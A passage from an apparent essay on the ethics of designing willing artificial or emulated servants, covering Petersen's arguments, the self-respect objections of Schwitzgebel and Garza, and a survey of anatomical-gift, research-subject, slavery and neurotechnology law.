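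Petersen argues that if evolution had produced someone with a strong urge to help others, nobody would think that person less free than we are. The machine could make an exact duplicate of that person, and Petersen sees no reason to think the duplicate would be less free. Petersen also argues that someone who loves doing laundry is not a mere means, because they pursue their own goals while serving ours.

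Critics say that such a life would be unfulfilling. Petersen doubts this, and argues that the launderer can't complain of having missed a better life, because a different person would have existed if the designer had chosen different desires. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen grants that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, but sees nothing wrong with making both.

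Petersen also argues that designers must not create people who will predictably be miserable or who crave dangerous work. If the launderers reason their way out of loving laundry, nobody may force them to continue. If the laundry runs out, we should dirty some clothes unnecessarily so they can keep washing. Petersen admits sometimes feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here", but gives the feeling little weight without an argument to support it.

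Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI with human-level moral status should have a proper appreciation of its own worth. Their clearest example of a being that lacks this is a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel, which recommends its own rump to diners and is delighted at the thought of becoming steaks. The cow has the same moral status as the diners but values its life less than their dinner, and its designers are to blame for that. Robo-Jeeves, an imaginary butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, has the same defect. His desires also follow his owner's so closely that if the owner's preferences became irrational, his would too.

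They are less certain about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wants above all to dive into the Sun and send back data. Its mission is worthwhile, and it isn't deferring to anyone in particular. But its history worries them. They contrast Sun Probe with a probe that has the same desires but grew up with robot parents, went to school and chose its career.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) answers Petersen's comparison with human employees by arguing that a dishwasher who likes the job has chosen it in their own interests and need not treat those interests as secondary. Schwitzgebel also argues that it would be odd if people ought to recognise everyone's moral worth except their own. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably not be persuaded, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure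 and very little suffering.

Other critics focus on control. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing such servants violates their autonomy. Pruss (2026) argues that people make artefacts for their own purposes, so making a person as an artefact treats that person as a mere means, even if the maker's purpose is for the person to live freely. This argument seems too broad, because parents who have a second child to keep the first company also have a purpose, and few people think they wrong the child. Pruss's better point is that the maker also decides what the person will fundamentally want, which parents control much less.

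The self-respect objection is convincing against the cow and Robo-Jeeves. It is weaker against Petersen's launderer, who could love laundry and still refuse to do it for an abusive employer. A designer could give the same person both a taste for humble work and total deference, and the deference is the more serious problem.

Even if Petersen is right, the argument doesn't justify editing an emulation of an existing person so that it enjoys being a processor. The non-identity reply works only for someone who would not otherwise have existed. An emulated person already has desires, and Petersen distinguishes brainwashing a person who has contrary desires from designing a new person. A brain grown with the right desires from the start would avoid this problem, but it would not be a copy of anyone, and it would need an upbringing. Its makers would also have duties to it like a parent's to a child,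 as *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues. Petersen also requires that the servants be free to change their minds, but that freedom means little if they can only output answers to a customer's questions.

### What existing law covers

Existing rules cover parts of this subject, mostly because their authors had something else in mind.

| Rules | What they cover | What they leave open |
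|---|---|---|
| Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 2006, a model law that most US states have adopted | Gifts of bodies and organs after death for transplant, therapy, research or education | Whether "research" includes keeping a whole brain working, and whether it could ever include commercial computing |
| US federal rules on research subjects | Living people in federally supported research, who may withdraw at any time | Dead donors, emulations and much privately funded work |
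| Bans on slavery | People whom others treat as property | Whether a revived brain or an emulation is a person in law |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology of November 2025 | Devices that record or alter the nervous system, including consent and mental privacy | How to enforce it, since it isn't binding, and whether an isolated brain or an emulation has the rights it describes |

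Research on donated brain tissue can fall outside the rules that protect research subjects. For *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, scientists collected brain tissue after death under the anatomical-gift law, and a review board decided that this was not human-subjects research. That is sensible for ordinary tissue samples, but under the same approach, a brain on a machine would get the protections for living subjects only once somebody decided that the donor might be alive again.

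International guidance barely covers research on the dead. The Declaration of Helsinki and the related Declaration of Taipei don't mention taking part in research after death, according to *Bridging minds*. Guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences only briefly extend the principles for living subjects to the dead. No international law harmonises donation after death either, as *Exploring the epigenetic landscape* points out, so a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

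Donors do not always make the decision themselves. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act lets adults make anatomical gifts before they die, but practice with brains is less consistent. The University of Pennsylvania's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises that in many US states only the legal next of kin can authorise a brain autopsy, and only after death. Someone who had carefully considered BrainEx and refused it might have to rely on a relative to honour that refusal.

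The bans on slavery would be the strongest protection for an awake brain. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. The definition doesn't mention cruelty or lack of consent, so it could cover someone who was content or had signed a contract. It should protect a living volunteer whose brain a company refused to return. A revived donor would first have to have their death certificate overturned. The bans would protect an emulation only if a court accepted that software can be a person. Until then, an owner who reset an emulation every hour would probably not be breaking any of these rules.
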